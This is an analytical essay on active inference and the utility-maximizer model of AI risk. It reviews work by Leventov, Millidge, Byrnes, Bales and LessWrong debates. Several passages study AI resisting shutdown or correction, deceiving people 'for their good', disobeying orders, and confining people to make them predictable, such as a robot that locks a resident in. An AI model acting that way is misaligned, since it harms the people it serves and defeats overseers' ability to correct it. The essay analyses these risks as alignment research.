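The risk term can even favor untried actions. In the simulations in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), some agents had preferences about the final goal but not about intermediate steps. At some point, these agents scored plans that would fail better than plans that would succeed, largely because the failing plans had low risk values. When an agent has no preference about where it is along the way, a vague forecast matches its preferences better than a definite one, so a plan it knows little about can look less risky. Another part of the calculation penalized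 unfamiliar plans, which partly offset this effect.

Some of the caution that writers attribute to active inference comes from having a model of the world. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that a reinforcement learner without such a model has to enter a dangerous state before it can learn to avoid it. An agent with a model can predict the danger and plan around it, whether it uses active inference or model-based reinforcement learning.

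### Asking before acting

An agent that minimizes ambiguity has a reason to seek clear observations, and the easiest way to get one about a person is often to ask. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant might begin with clarifying questions to make sure it has understood a request. They also expect an "empathetic agent", meaning one that models other agents' mental states, to ask about people's plans and well-being. If they are right, such an assistant would discover many misunderstandings before they caused harm.

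Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete the old reports. The assistant thinks the user is equally likely to mean everything from last year or only the drafts that later versions replaced. One question would settle the matter, with an expected information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the assistant were 99% sure of one interpretation, the expected gain would be only 0.056 nats, and a small penalty for bothering the user could be enough to stop it from asking. The calculation is the same whether or not that confidence is justified, so an assistant that is confident but wrong has little reason to ask, even though it most needs the answer.

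People look for their keys under a streetlight because they prefer clear observations. The same preference could distort the questions an agent asks. The agent might ask for a yes or no when the true answer is complicated, or consult people who give plain answers instead of the people the decision affects most.

### Harm, empathy and deception

An agent can learn exactly what someone wants and still have no preference for that person to get it. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues therefore consider agents that have preferences about other people's well-being, which they define as follows:

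well-being(t) = log P(d) = −harm(t)

Here P is the person's own generative model and d is the data that the person has at time t, so harm equals surprise. If the person's model gave the data a probability of one half, the harm is 0.69 nats, and if it gave them one in a thousand, the harm is 6.9 nats. The definition assumes that a person's generative model contains their preferences. On this view, an AI system is aligned with someone if its actions have a high probability under that person's model of how things should go. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues note that this is not enough to make a system useful, since a rock lying still also behaves as people expect.

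The definition counts only the data that reach the person. If a doctor hides a bad test result, the patient's data stay close to what the patient's model predicted, so by this definition the patient is unharmed until they find out. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues concede that a benevolent agent may still deceive people, as with a white lie, because manipulating them can improve their well-being. They also expect that such an agent would sometimes disobey explicit orders, and suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough.

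The definition also handles people who get used to bad treatment poorly. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues allow preferences to change with experience. Someone who has endured neglect for years may come to expect it, and further neglect would then count as less harmful under the definition.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues also warn that empathy alone does not guarantee benevolence or safety. A rival with an accurate model of someone can use it to manipulate or deceive them. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated understanding from concern in a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets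 nothing. The agents scored their actions with this formula:

G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

The weight an agent gives to its partner's outcome is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues ran each pairing 25 times, for 100 rounds each. Agents with λ = 0 always defected against each other. The researchers then let these agents learn about their partners during play and rewarded them for finding out how much their partners cared about them. Both agents still defected in 96% of rounds. When agents with the same ability to learn had a λ of 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. In this game, cooperation came from concern for the partner's points rather than from curiosity or better prediction.

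The concerned agents were easy to exploit. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a self-interested partner and fell behind by about 5 points per round. It also cooperated with a program that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly.

Planning further ahead sometimes increased cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a program that copies the other player's last move, agents with a λ of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when they planned one move ahead and in 95% when they planned two. But when an agent with a λ of 0.4 played a partner with the same λ, planning three moves ahead instead of one reduced mutual cooperation from 53% to 46%.

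The simulation does not test the caution argument, because the agents computed their choices from the game's points instead of a preference distribution. The researchers also set λ by hand, so the results can't show whether an active inference agent would develop concern for others. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues expect the same result from any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes.

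### Convergence on a shared model

Some active inference writers expect concern for others to emerge as agents come to share a model. An agent's surroundings include other agents, so it encounters fewer surprises if it predicts them well. This is easier when the others are similar to it, because it can then use its model of itself to predict them. Two agents that talk and adopt some of each other's beliefs therefore become easier for each other to predict.

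In *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) measure the gap between two agents' beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They expect repeated exchanges to bring this gap close to zero under suitable conditions. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that whole populations may converge on the same model and preferences, though perhaps only over evolutionary time. They argue that each agent's goal would then be the group's goal.

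That conclusion depends on what the shared preferences are about. Two people who both want the last seat on a bus are in conflict because they have the same preference. The self-interested agents in the prisoner's dilemma were also alike in design and preferences over points, but each wanted the 5 points for itself. Convergence removes the conflict only if the agents come to prefer the same states of the world, such as a particular person having the seat.

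Good results for each agent also do not guarantee a good result for the group. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated active inference agents in repeated two- and three-player games whose payoffs changed during play. They found that the agents did not necessarily minimize expected free energy for the group as a whole. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues warn that a society can settle into an arrangement in which a few agents harm the others by controlling them.

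We can't tell from agreement alone whose beliefs changed. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one agent hardly revises its beliefs while the other revises its own heavily to match. They suggest that the first agent may have more social power. The divergence between their beliefs still falls to zero, as it does when two agents learn from each other. If one agent were a persuasive AI system and the other a person, the person might do most of the changing. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues add that beliefs may not converge at all if one agent is deceiving or manipulating the other.

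### Predictability through control

An agent can also make people predictable by restricting them. Imagine a household robot that brings a resident medicine at nine each evening. Its preference distribution assigns 97% probability to the resident being in the bedroom at that time and 1% to each of three other rooms. If the robot does nothing, the resident is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, and the risk is 2.08. If it asks the resident to come to the bedroom, which works nine times in ten, the risk falls to 0.05. Locking the resident in the bedroom beforehand reduces the risk to 0.03, so the robot locks the door, assuming it can always see where the resident is.

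If the designers anticipated this, they could prevent it by adding a preference that assigns a 1% probability to the resident being locked in, which would raise the risk of locking the door by 4.6. Confinement would probably also count as harm under Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues' definition, since the resident's own model gives it a low probability. That would deter the robot only if its preferences included the resident's well-being.

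Rhinehart and colleagues observed simulated agents learning to control their surroundings in this way. They gave the agents no task and rewarded them only for keeping their beliefs about the world concentrated on a few familiar states. They illustrate the idea with an agent that doesn't know where a goat has wandered. The agent finds the goat, then builds a fence around it.

In one of the researchers' simulations, colored particles moved around a room next to an empty one, and an agent could stop a particle by tagging it. Agents with the researchers' main reward found and stopped the particles. Agents rewarded only for information gain found the particles and watched them, while agents rewarded for unsurprising observations often hid in the empty room. In a second simulation, agents with the main reward froze a bouncing box. In the monster game, they shot the monsters, although the researchers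 never rewarded them for it.

This reward is related to expected free energy but differs from it because no designer wrote a preference distribution, and the agents treated whatever they had experienced so far as normal. The results are therefore indirect evidence about active inference agents, though they show that an agent can learn to reduce its uncertainty by controlling things. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent like theirs might learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would better avoid future uncertainty. They also expect several robots with this objective to learn to trap or disable one another.

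Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Possible Principles*, see a similar tendency in social life. They argue that an agent seeking as much control as possible would try to "make parts of other agents more predictable and useful" to itself. The easiest way is often to make the other agents' models more like its own. Powerful agents can also reduce their own uncertainty while increasing everyone else's.

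The possibility of control also complicates Wen's prediction that the drive to minimize surprise will make agents responsive to correction. An agent surprised by a correction can avoid further surprises of this kind by revising its model and behaving differently, or by making itself harder to correct. Minimizing surprise gives it a reason to do either, so its choice depends on its other preferences and on which option is easier.

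## Active inference writers who keep the warning about risk

Some people who work with active inference agree that utility maximization is the wrong model of an intelligent agent, yet still expect advanced AI to be dangerous. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, has argued this at the greatest length. He holds that active inference gives Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis a mathematical form rather than refuting it.

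### Instrumental convergence as free energy minimization

Leventov set out the argument in a 2022 forum post. Active inference doesn't fix how far ahead an agent should look when it plans. Leventov thinks the intuitive answer is its entire lifetime, which for an AI might have no end. The agent would then add up the expected free energy of every future step:

G_total = G(1) + G(2) + G(3) + …

If the steps never end, the total is infinite, so the agent can't rank its plans by their totals. Leventov argues that it can still make progress by getting better at planning further ahead and at carrying out its plans. He concludes that we can equate instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy.

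Whether an agent improves its equipment can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a heating agent scores 0.05 each night, where lower is better, and could rewire the house so that every later night scores 0.02. The work leaves the house without heating control for one night, which adds 2 to the total. An agent that plans a month ahead would save only about 30 × 0.03 = 0.9, so it leaves the wiring alone. An agent that plans three years ahead would save about 33, so it does the work. The sums could be the same whether the agent prefers 20°C or 15°C, so agents with conflicting goals can have the same reason to improve their equipment.

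But those two agents would still set the thermostat differently, even though both would be minimizing expected free energy. Instrumental convergence covers only the behavior they share, and that behavior depends on a long planning horizon, which Leventov assumes. He therefore goes too far in equating instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy, although the two are connected.

In *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, Leventov distinguishes active inference as a recipe for building agents from active inference as a theory of agency, meaning a standard for judging any agent, however it works inside. He writes that the standard "exactly equals instrumental convergence". Engineers who want an agent to have other qualities must get them from elsewhere, and in its most general form the theory doesn't specify where an agent's preferences come from. Leventov adds that a different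 design might meet the standard and also supply the extra qualities, so someone could accept his theory of agency and still have no reason to build active inference machines.

In the 2022 post, Leventov also worries that an AI might believe it is a free energy minimizing agent. Leventov describes this belief as an important implicit preference in people. An AI that had it might in some situations rank this preference above any that its designers had added for safety. Leaving the belief out might not help, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would probably form it after reading the research literature, or even without it.

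An AI might prefer to let its operators switch it off but also expect, with great precision, to go on existing. A shutdown order would put the two in conflict, and the more precise one could determine what the AI does. However, an agent that obeys the order because it strongly prefers obedience also minimizes free energy. The worry requires the AI to go from believing "I minimize free energy" to believing "I should continue to exist", and the first belief alone does not imply the second. Leventov himself was unsure whether the human version of the first belief had any non-trivial content.

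He was also unsure whether advanced AI had to take this form. He thought unconstrained reinforcement learning would probably produce active inference agents. A penalty during training might prevent this, he thought, but he couldn't see how to apply one to a system without explicit models. He suggested making people part of the AI's boundary, so that it could perceive the world only by talking to them. That dependence would also give the AI a strong reason to make those people predictable.

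In a later discussion of reward learning, a forum user asked Leventov whether engineers could design AI that doesn't maximize a utility or minimize a cost. He answered that they could, by choosing active inference or one of several related designs that minimize a form of energy. He called this a deep philosophical departure, not just a change of name. But he warned that it "doesn't save you from instrumental convergence", which could be as bad for people as a paperclip maximizer. He recommended research on mild optimization, which looks for agents that don't push their objective as far as they can, to anyone who wanted to avoid instrumental convergence entirely.

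### What the change of theory buys

Leventov argues that active inference is useful mainly because it clarifies what a goal is, even if it doesn't remove the danger. "Goals are just beliefs about the future", he writes in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He thinks this definition helps with safety planning because it doesn't depend on an AI's design, and nobody knows what design the first human-level AI will have.

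The definition also suggests where to look for goals. In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* (2022), Leventov imagines active inference agents that store their beliefs explicitly and succeed only by exchanging explicit beliefs with one another. Keeping a secret belief would use energy and bring no reward, so he expects the agents to store their goals openly too. Wen relies on a similar idea when he proposes writing an agent's preferences in English. Leventov's argument holds only if no agent can gain by breaking the arrangement, and he leaves open whether anyone could build such a stable system.

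Leventov extends the idea to neural networks, in which researchers can sometimes find features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. He argues that having a goal means believing "I'm an agent that pursues goal X", so a network's goals should appear as connections between its feature for itself and its features for the things it pursues. He concludes that very good tools for interpreting networks are necessary, and nearly sufficient, to deal with the purely technical part of the risk.

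To reach that conclusion, Leventov assumes that a network can't pursue a goal without representing itself as pursuing it. But a chess program steers toward winning even if it has no concept of itself. Leventov also assumes that the relevant features will become visible before a system is clever enough to hide them. He considers the alternative extremely unlikely but offers no experiment to support this.

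Leventov sees another advantage in the theory, which is that it applies at every scale. Cells, people, companies and societies all count as agents, and small agents can make up larger ones. He applies this to successive versions of an AI model. Companies build successors to the models that people find useful and abandon the failures, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Over many versions, the series behaves as if it were trying to make society depend on it, even if no single model plans anything. The developers do plan, and Leventov counts their beliefs as part of the larger agent.

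Leventov therefore warns that changes in the economy and society could be as disastrous as a deceptive AI, and as hard to prevent. The classic argument mostly omits this risk. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a social network whose algorithms polarize users because people with extreme views click more predictably. Leventov expects AI teachers to have a similar effect. People now learn mostly in groups of 10 to 20, but a single AI might teach hundreds of thousands, who would all pick up its vocabulary and ideas.

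Leventov also expects AI systems to deal increasingly with one another, because similar systems can predict each other more easily. He doubts that a world shared by people and such systems would be stable, because digital systems don't need living things to exist and may have little use for people once they train each other directly. These forecasts rest on an analogy with physics and biology, not on measurements. Ordinary market competition would also explain why useful models get successors, without invoking free energy.

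### Agents that maintain themselves

A LessWrong discussion produced a different account of which AI systems the theory covers. owencb (2024) pointed out in *Decomposing Agency* that goals, planning, knowledge of the situation and the means to act could come from separate systems, so advanced AI might not consist of humanlike individuals. In reply, the user edbs argued that an agent is above all a persistent boundary with an interior behind it.

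A cubic meter of rock has a lasting boundary, but a push on its surface travels straight through, so in this sense it has no interior. A cubic meter of air has an interior but soon disperses. A living organism has both an interior and a lasting boundary. A computer program is an intermediate case, since its boundary lasts mainly because people protect it.

To connect persistence with free energy, edbs reasoned that an agent can survive in only some conditions and its surroundings vary, so it must observe where it is and steer toward those conditions. edbs added that the agent must also learn, because the surroundings keep changing. A skeptic replied that bacteria in a perfectly uniform environment would eventually lose the machinery for observing and learning about it, yet would still regulate themselves and reproduce. When another commenter asked for a proof, edbs suggested some papers but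 was comfortable assuming the point without proof.

One commenter on *Decomposing Agency* then described a predictor connected to controls that keep some quantity steady, for instance to recommend content. The commenter argued that, with enough power, such a system could do serious harm without any drive to preserve itself. edbs agreed that AI systems need not minimize free energy if people build, maintain and support them, and called such systems "powerful smart-tools". But edbs thought active inference must apply to an AI that could improve itself without help, because it would have to maintain its own boundary. On this view, both kinds of AI are dangerous, but the theory describes only the self-maintaining kind.

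This would limit what we can learn from active inference about AI that companies operate and repair, but it would make the theory relevant to the self-improving machine of the classic argument. But edbs derives the need for self-maintenance from the assumption that the machine is independent, and free energy adds little to that. The two cases also overlap, because an AI that depends on people can persist by being something they want to keep, as Leventov's successive models do.

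In *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026), independent researcher Trevor Buteau draws a more hopeful conclusion about self-improvement. Buteau argues that an active inference agent has a built-in brake, because it can't easily predict how it would perceive the world after changing its own perception. The resulting uncertainty raises the expected free energy of the change, and the increase compounds if the agent keeps modifying itself. But this doesn't rule out self-modification, because an agent that expected large enough gains might accept the uncertainty, just as the heating agent accepted a bad night because it expected a thousand better ones.

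### The cost of separating goals from intelligence

Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the white paper with Friston and colleagues, questions a different part of the classic picture, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, he distinguishes the claim that engineers could design a machine to pursue any goal from the claim that a single machine could switch between arbitrary goals while running. His argument concerns only the second claim.

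A machine can switch goals freely if it keeps its world model, planner and reward function separate. The planner uses the world model to predict each action's results and the reward function to rank them. To make such a heating controller save fuel instead of keeping the room warm, an engineer would replace only the reward function.

Planning every step in this way takes a lot of computing. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn directly which actions tend to work, so most of the planning happens during training. These systems act quickly, but what they learn for one reward may work very badly for another. Some also learn only the facts that matter for their reward. A controller trained for warmth might never learn what fuel costs, so it would lack that information if it were given a new goal.

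Millidge therefore sees full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. The steepness of that trade-off could determine whether the future contains one dominant general system, several general systems or a very large number of narrow ones. The trade-off gives a practical reason for the entanglement of goals and intelligence that Scarfe described, and it weakens the case for assuming a single all-purpose superintelligence by default.

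The difficulty of switching goals does not make a specialized machine safe, because a system trained from the start on one harmful goal has no need to switch. One reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* objected that the orthogonality thesis is mainly about design, and Millidge agreed that he needed a better name for his own idea. Another reader replied that only a very weak form of orthogonality is needed for dangerous AI to be the default. A further comment suggested that goals close to a system's training are easy to instill, which helps while developers train systems to chat but could make alignment harder once they train them to win long-term games.

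### Later views

Leventov has become less attached to active inference as a theory. By 2023, he was calling it "doomed" as a general theory of agency because most thinking systems can't combine all their beliefs into one consistent probability distribution. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is also wrong in general but still useful. That December, he wrote in *Refinement of active inference agency ontology* that no theory of agency is foundational and that people should judge each one as an engineering tool. He still thought systems that plan with an explicit world model were probably safer than the alternatives, but considered the published case for this incomplete.

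Leventov has also shifted his attention from single agents to institutions. In later forum comments, he wrote that researchers overemphasize aligning AI with human values, and that safety needs good laws and norms as well as engineering. He helped propose the Gaia Network, in which people and machines would share parts of their world models to make decisions together. He still wanted the network's agents to minimize free energy. He does not withdraw his earlier warning about instrumental convergence in any of this work.

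Millidge's views on the theory have changed more. He began his doctorate hoping that active inference would improve on reinforcement learning, but when he scaled it up with neural networks, the results were similar to those of existing methods. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), he calls the two approaches "essentially isomorphic" and the evidence from neuroscience quite weak. He still sees a use for the theory's treatment of uncertainty. He argues that a machine that fills the world with one worthless object is too certain of its utility function, and that sensibly calibrating this uncertainty would solve the problem. The machine would also need a reasonable range of alternative goals, since it could be aware of its uncertainty and still consider only bad ones.

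The objection to utility maximizers combines a claim about theory with a claim about danger, and people can accept either without the other, as Leventov's and Millidge's positions show. Even if the two formalisms were proved equivalent, we still wouldn't know whether an agent with a particular preference distribution would resist shutdown. We also couldn't conclude that utility maximization better explains how an active inference agent works just because the agent resisted shutdown.

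## Why alignment theorists kept the utility maximizer as a model

In a long LessWrong debate with Leventov, several alignment theorists argued that the utility maximizer is a useful model for thinking about AI risk, even for someone who doubts that any real agent maximizes expected utility. They said that a theorist can reason from the maximizer's fixed properties, and that an agent might keep those properties even if it could rewrite itself. They also argued that an agent is dangerous because it can steer toward outcomes, whatever formula it uses.

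### A model with fixed properties

One defender asked what the critics wanted to study instead. A theory of a wider class of agents would support fewer conclusions, because each conclusion would have to hold for every agent in the class. For example, a utility maximizer that prefers a warm room to a cold one will always prefer a higher chance of warmth. This isn't true of every agent in the wider class, which includes the active inference controller that passed over the furnace that never fails. If the critics have a different, safer class in mind, they need to say what it is and which of its properties will last. The defender added that nobody knows how to align even a utility maximizer, which is already a simplified case.

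Another participant said that theorists have no good mathematics for goal-directed agents that don't maximize expected utility. The economist Robert Aumann dropped the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options, but the resulting utility function is no longer unique. These are good reasons to study maximizers first, though they give no reason to expect that anybody will build one.

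Reflective stability gives a better reason. A way of thinking is reflectively stable if an agent that thinks that way would find it unacceptable to stop. *Reflective stability*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, contrasts a paperclip maximizer, which builds only other paperclip maximizers, with an agent that accepts any good enough plan. Suppose a heating agent accepts every plan with at least a 95% chance of a warm room. It would approve a successor with the same rule, but it would also approve one that makes the chance of warmth as high as possible, because that successor meets the 95% threshold too. The agent may therefore turn itself into a maximizer.

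This is a problem for Friston and colleagues, who equate self-evidencing with a kind of satisficing. Expected free energy gives their agents some protection, because it rewards a close match to the preference distribution. An agent whose preferred probability of warmth is 95% would rate a successor that guarantees warmth slightly worse than one that keeps the room warm 95% of the time. But this difference shrinks as the preferred probability approaches 100%, and a small saving in fuel could outweigh it. The protection also extends only to what the preferences cover. If they cover only temperature, the agent has no objection to whatever else its successor does to keep the room warm.

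The defender claimed only that maximizers are less obviously reflectively unstable than any other design the defender knew. An alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong as TsviBT has explained why reflective stability matters. A highly capable mind must have a source of new knowledge, and acquiring that knowledge changes the mind deeply. Strong goals act on everything inside the mind while it changes, so a feature will disappear unless something makes it stay. Most features do not last, so anyone who wants the feature "this machine doesn't kill all humans" to last has to know what makes features last.

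TsviBT also applies this argument to the utility maximizer. An engineer could write down a utility function, a set of beliefs and a procedure for picking the best action, but the mind's real source of agency might lie elsewhere and later replace all three. So the argument gives more support to worrying about stability than to using the maximizer as a model. One commenter found the argument too unclear to analyze, especially the step from new knowledge to deep change.

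Another commenter proposed studying agents made of smaller agents, an idea the active inference white paper also relies on. TsviBT suspected that this would leave agency itself unexplained, like explaining a car as four smaller cars, one at each wheel. The commenter answered with a sketch that starts from active inference and adds that thinking uses energy. In this sketch, minds eventually use less energy by specializing and trading than by continuing to grow. This may explain why the world contains many limited minds instead of one huge one, but it doesn't explain how a designer could make a particular goal last.

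### Leventov's limit of agency

Leventov understood the defender to claim that agents approach utility maximization as they become more capable. He replied that the free energy principle already identifies a different limit, in which the agent predicts its environment perfectly. A self-modifying agent would first become generally intelligent, then become as good as possible at pursuing instrumentally convergent goals, and then predict its surroundings as well as possible. Its states would then be so closely correlated with its surroundings that an outside observer couldn't tell the two apart. Leventov concluded that reasoning about unbounded agents isn't useful here, because at the limit there is no longer an agent.

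He also claimed that active inference agents are reflectively stable by construction, because they act to go on being themselves, which he thought any agent would want on reflection. He allowed an exception for agents that come to prefer not to exist, as some people do.

The defender answered that the point was about reflective stability, not a limit of agency, and admitted not understanding the free energy principle. They then asked whether Leventov meant that all agents would eventually turn themselves into something like a rock.

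The defender was right about the limit, since Leventov had rebutted a claim that nobody had made. Leventov's claim about stability was relevant, but it concerned the wrong kind. He said that however agents redefine themselves, they will then want to be what they have become. An AI that cared about people on Monday and only about paperclips on Tuesday would fit this description on both days. Alignment requires the AI to keep caring about people through such a change, and nothing in Leventov's argument suggests that it would.

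The question about rocks doesn't refute Leventov's view either. In his sequence, an agent becomes extremely good at acquiring resources and protecting itself long before it merges with its surroundings. People would have to survive that earlier stage, which Leventov himself considers dangerous.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski was also unimpressed when Leventov, in *All of Roman Leventov's Comments + Replies*, proposed a definition of agency based mainly on active inference. Under this definition, something is an agent to an observer who predicts its behavior by assuming that it acts on its own generative model. Demski replied that having a model should mean systematically correcting it from experience, often with outside help, as students do with notebooks and teachers. He then called active inference a "not-particularly-great scheme for injecting randomness into actions" to encourage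 exploration. That description is unfair to expected free energy, because a controller that checks the thermometer out of uncertainty isn't acting at random.

### Capability comes from steering toward outcomes

A third defense would hold even if nobody ever built a utility maximizer. *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, an essay that grew out of the LessWrong discussion, begins with the observation that the world contains many small tasks that are useful to solve repeatedly. A capable AI must have gotten its solutions to these tasks from some process. In ordinary programming, a programmer notices the tasks and writes a solution for each.

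In the discussion, the defender who made this argument compared a language model, which learns the solutions people have written down, with an agent that chooses actions for their consequences and can also find solutions nobody has thought of. The defender regarded utility maximization as the essence of choosing actions this way, and expected a system that only imitates people to reach the frontier of human ability but not go far beyond it. On this view, a far more capable system would have to choose actions for their consequences, so the classic argument would apply to it.

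In *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user DragonGod disputed the limit on imitation. DragonGod argued that much human text reports facts about the world, so predicting it accurately means predicting the processes that produced it, which would take vastly superhuman abilities. A reader replied that perfectly imitating a chimpanzee might also take superhuman intelligence, yet the imitation would be no cleverer than a chimpanzee. Both points can be true, because a system may need great ability to predict people and still show only human ability in its output.

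DragonGod also doubted that systems that search directly for the best output can compete in complicated environments. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that a planner can work at a high level and leave the details to habit. Someone who decides to make coffee doesn't plan each movement of the hand. Ruthenis agreed that people usually keep changing their aims, but noted that a person set on earning a first million dollars can behave for a long time like an agent with a single fixed goal. By this account, an AI could still carry out a dangerous plan even if the maximizer is a poor model of its behavior overall.

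Leventov replied that an agent can choose actions for their consequences without maximizing utility, and offered active inference as an example. He agreed with nearly everything the defender had said about danger, and said that AI could disempower people even if far-superhuman intelligence proved impossible. Whether he was right to reject the defender's formula depends on the mathematics, because Beck told the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, in *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*, that free energy agents and reinforcement learners can be mapped onto each other.

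### Wanting and expecting

The argument about steering assumes that an agent has goals, and Byrnes thinks active inference misdescribes them. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) accepts that the brain's cortex predicts sensations and learns from its mistakes. But in a passage added in December 2024, Byrnes objects that wanting something differs from expecting it, and either can occur without the other. For example, a patient may expect bad news from a doctor and dread it. He had never seen an active inference writer address this in a way that made sense to him.

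Byrnes also argues that perception and action require different kinds of learning. If someone expects a ball to bounce and it doesn't, they see what they should have predicted. If their action turns out badly, they don't see which other action would have worked. An algorithm that needs to be given the right answer can therefore improve predictions, but it can't learn what to do. For this reason, Byrnes thinks that describing both with a single equation obscures how brains work, even if the equation is correct.

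In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov answered that two separate algorithms can still be worth studying as one system. Engineers study pairs of neural networks that train against each other this way. He also argued that perception exists to guide action, so a theory of perception alone would leave out what perception is for.

Leventov conceded a good deal about goals. He wrote that the free energy principle describes beliefs about the present, and that he was not convinced by the usual step from there to preferences about the future. He preferred to treat active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, with preferences as an extra assumption. His reply, from March 2023, does not address the objection Byrnes added in 2024.

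The version of active inference with separate prediction and preference models offers an answer. With the heater off, the midnight controller's prediction model gives a cold room a probability of 70%, while its preference model gives it 5%. The controller can therefore expect a cold room without preferring one. This makes the mathematics work but weakens Leventov's claim that goals are just beliefs about the future. The agent keeps its preference even when its forecast differs, so the preference isn't a forecast and behaves like a goal in the ordinary sense. Alignment theorists would ask where it came from and whether it would last, as they do with any goal.

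### Criticism of the coherence argument from within the field

Philosophers and alignment researchers had their own doubts about the maximizer. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the coherence argument step by step. It depends on a theorem about agents whose preferences obey four rules:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
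- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and will keep B when that chance is large enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the remaining probability goes to the same third option.

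Any agent that obeys all four rules behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. To conclude that advanced AI will behave this way, one also has to show that breaking any of the rules exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and that advanced AI will avoid such losses. Bales adds that the result is of little use unless it also helps us predict what the AI will do.

Bales finds that the argument fails at continuity. An agent that will not accept any risk of C, however small, would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk. Each payment removes a risk, so the agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss, though its payments may look foolish. Bales sees no strong reason to think that advanced AI would refuse to make them. An active inference agent also accepts no risk of a catastrophe if it gives that catastrophe a preferred probability of exactly zero, because any chance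 of the catastrophe then makes a plan's penalty infinite.

Completeness is also in dispute. Suppose a household agent can't rank a loud heater that warms the room well against a quiet one that warms it less, and still can't rank them if getting the loud heater means losing $10. No utility function fits these preferences, because the loud heater would need the same score as the quiet one both with and without the $10 loss, yet the agent prefers to keep the money. A trader could try to exploit the agent by giving it the quiet heater in exchange for the loud one, and then giving back the loud heater in exchange for the quiet one plus $10.

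The agent can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. DragonGod argued on such grounds that an agent can be impossible to exploit without having a single fixed utility function. The forum user niplav objected that an agent offered only two options must either reliably pick one, which reveals a preference, or pick at random, which probably makes it exploitable. But the cautious household agent keeps whichever heater it already has, so its choice depends on its history, and no ranking of the heaters alone would predict it.

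Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave a more promising reply in the same exchange. An agent with incomplete preferences acts like a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose one deal gives 10 points to the member who wants warmth and takes 1 point from the member who wants quiet, and another does the reverse. The committee rejects both, although accepting both would leave each member 9 points ahead. In a world that offers many such deals, committees whose members learn to bargain will do better, and bargaining fills the gaps in the committees' preferences. Gietelink Oldenziel therefore wanted theorems about which agents selection produces, rather than about ideal agents.

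Active inference agents don't have gaps of this kind, because expected free energy gives every plan a number. The agent can therefore compare any two plans, and its rankings never go in circles. But those rankings can break the rule of independence. When the midnight controller's preferred probability of warmth was 95%, it ranked a heater that works nine nights in ten above a furnace that always works. A utility maximizer would not do this, because it never ranks a gamble above the gamble's best possible result.

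This makes the controller exploitable. Suppose it has the nine-in-ten gamble for free, and before dawn a trader tells it the result. Its risk is now 0.05 if the room will be warm and 3.00 if the room will be cold. In either case, the trader offers to replace the result with a fresh nine-in-ten gamble for a penny. The fresh gamble's risk is 0.02, so if losing a penny matters little to the controller, it pays either way and ends up with the gamble it started with and a penny less.

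The controller could avoid paying by sticking to the plan it would have made at the start, when it could see that paying would cost a penny and change nothing else. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant built a general objection on this idea. In his terms, an "updateless" agent still cares about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Bales mentions the objection in a footnote, as a suggestion that the whole argument fails under a rival decision theory.

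A standard thought experiment shows why an agent might want to keep taking into account an outcome it knows didn't happen. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975 on average, and one that would refuse can expect nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs the agent $50. An agent that ignores the heads case after seeing tails is therefore not reflectively stable, because if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself an agent that pays.

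Garrabrant pointed out that the usual argument for independence assumes that an agent ignores the other case. If stable agents don't ignore it, traders can't exploit them that way, and they don't need to obey independence. The defenders' best reason for using the maximizer therefore counts against it. But Garrabrant concluded only that rational agents don't need utility functions, though they can have them, and that AI systems would probably not yet be updateless when people lost control of them. One participant replied that updateless reasoning has a serious flaw of its own, because it lacks a good account of what makes decisions consistent with one another. This participant thought neither theory was complete enough to refute the other.

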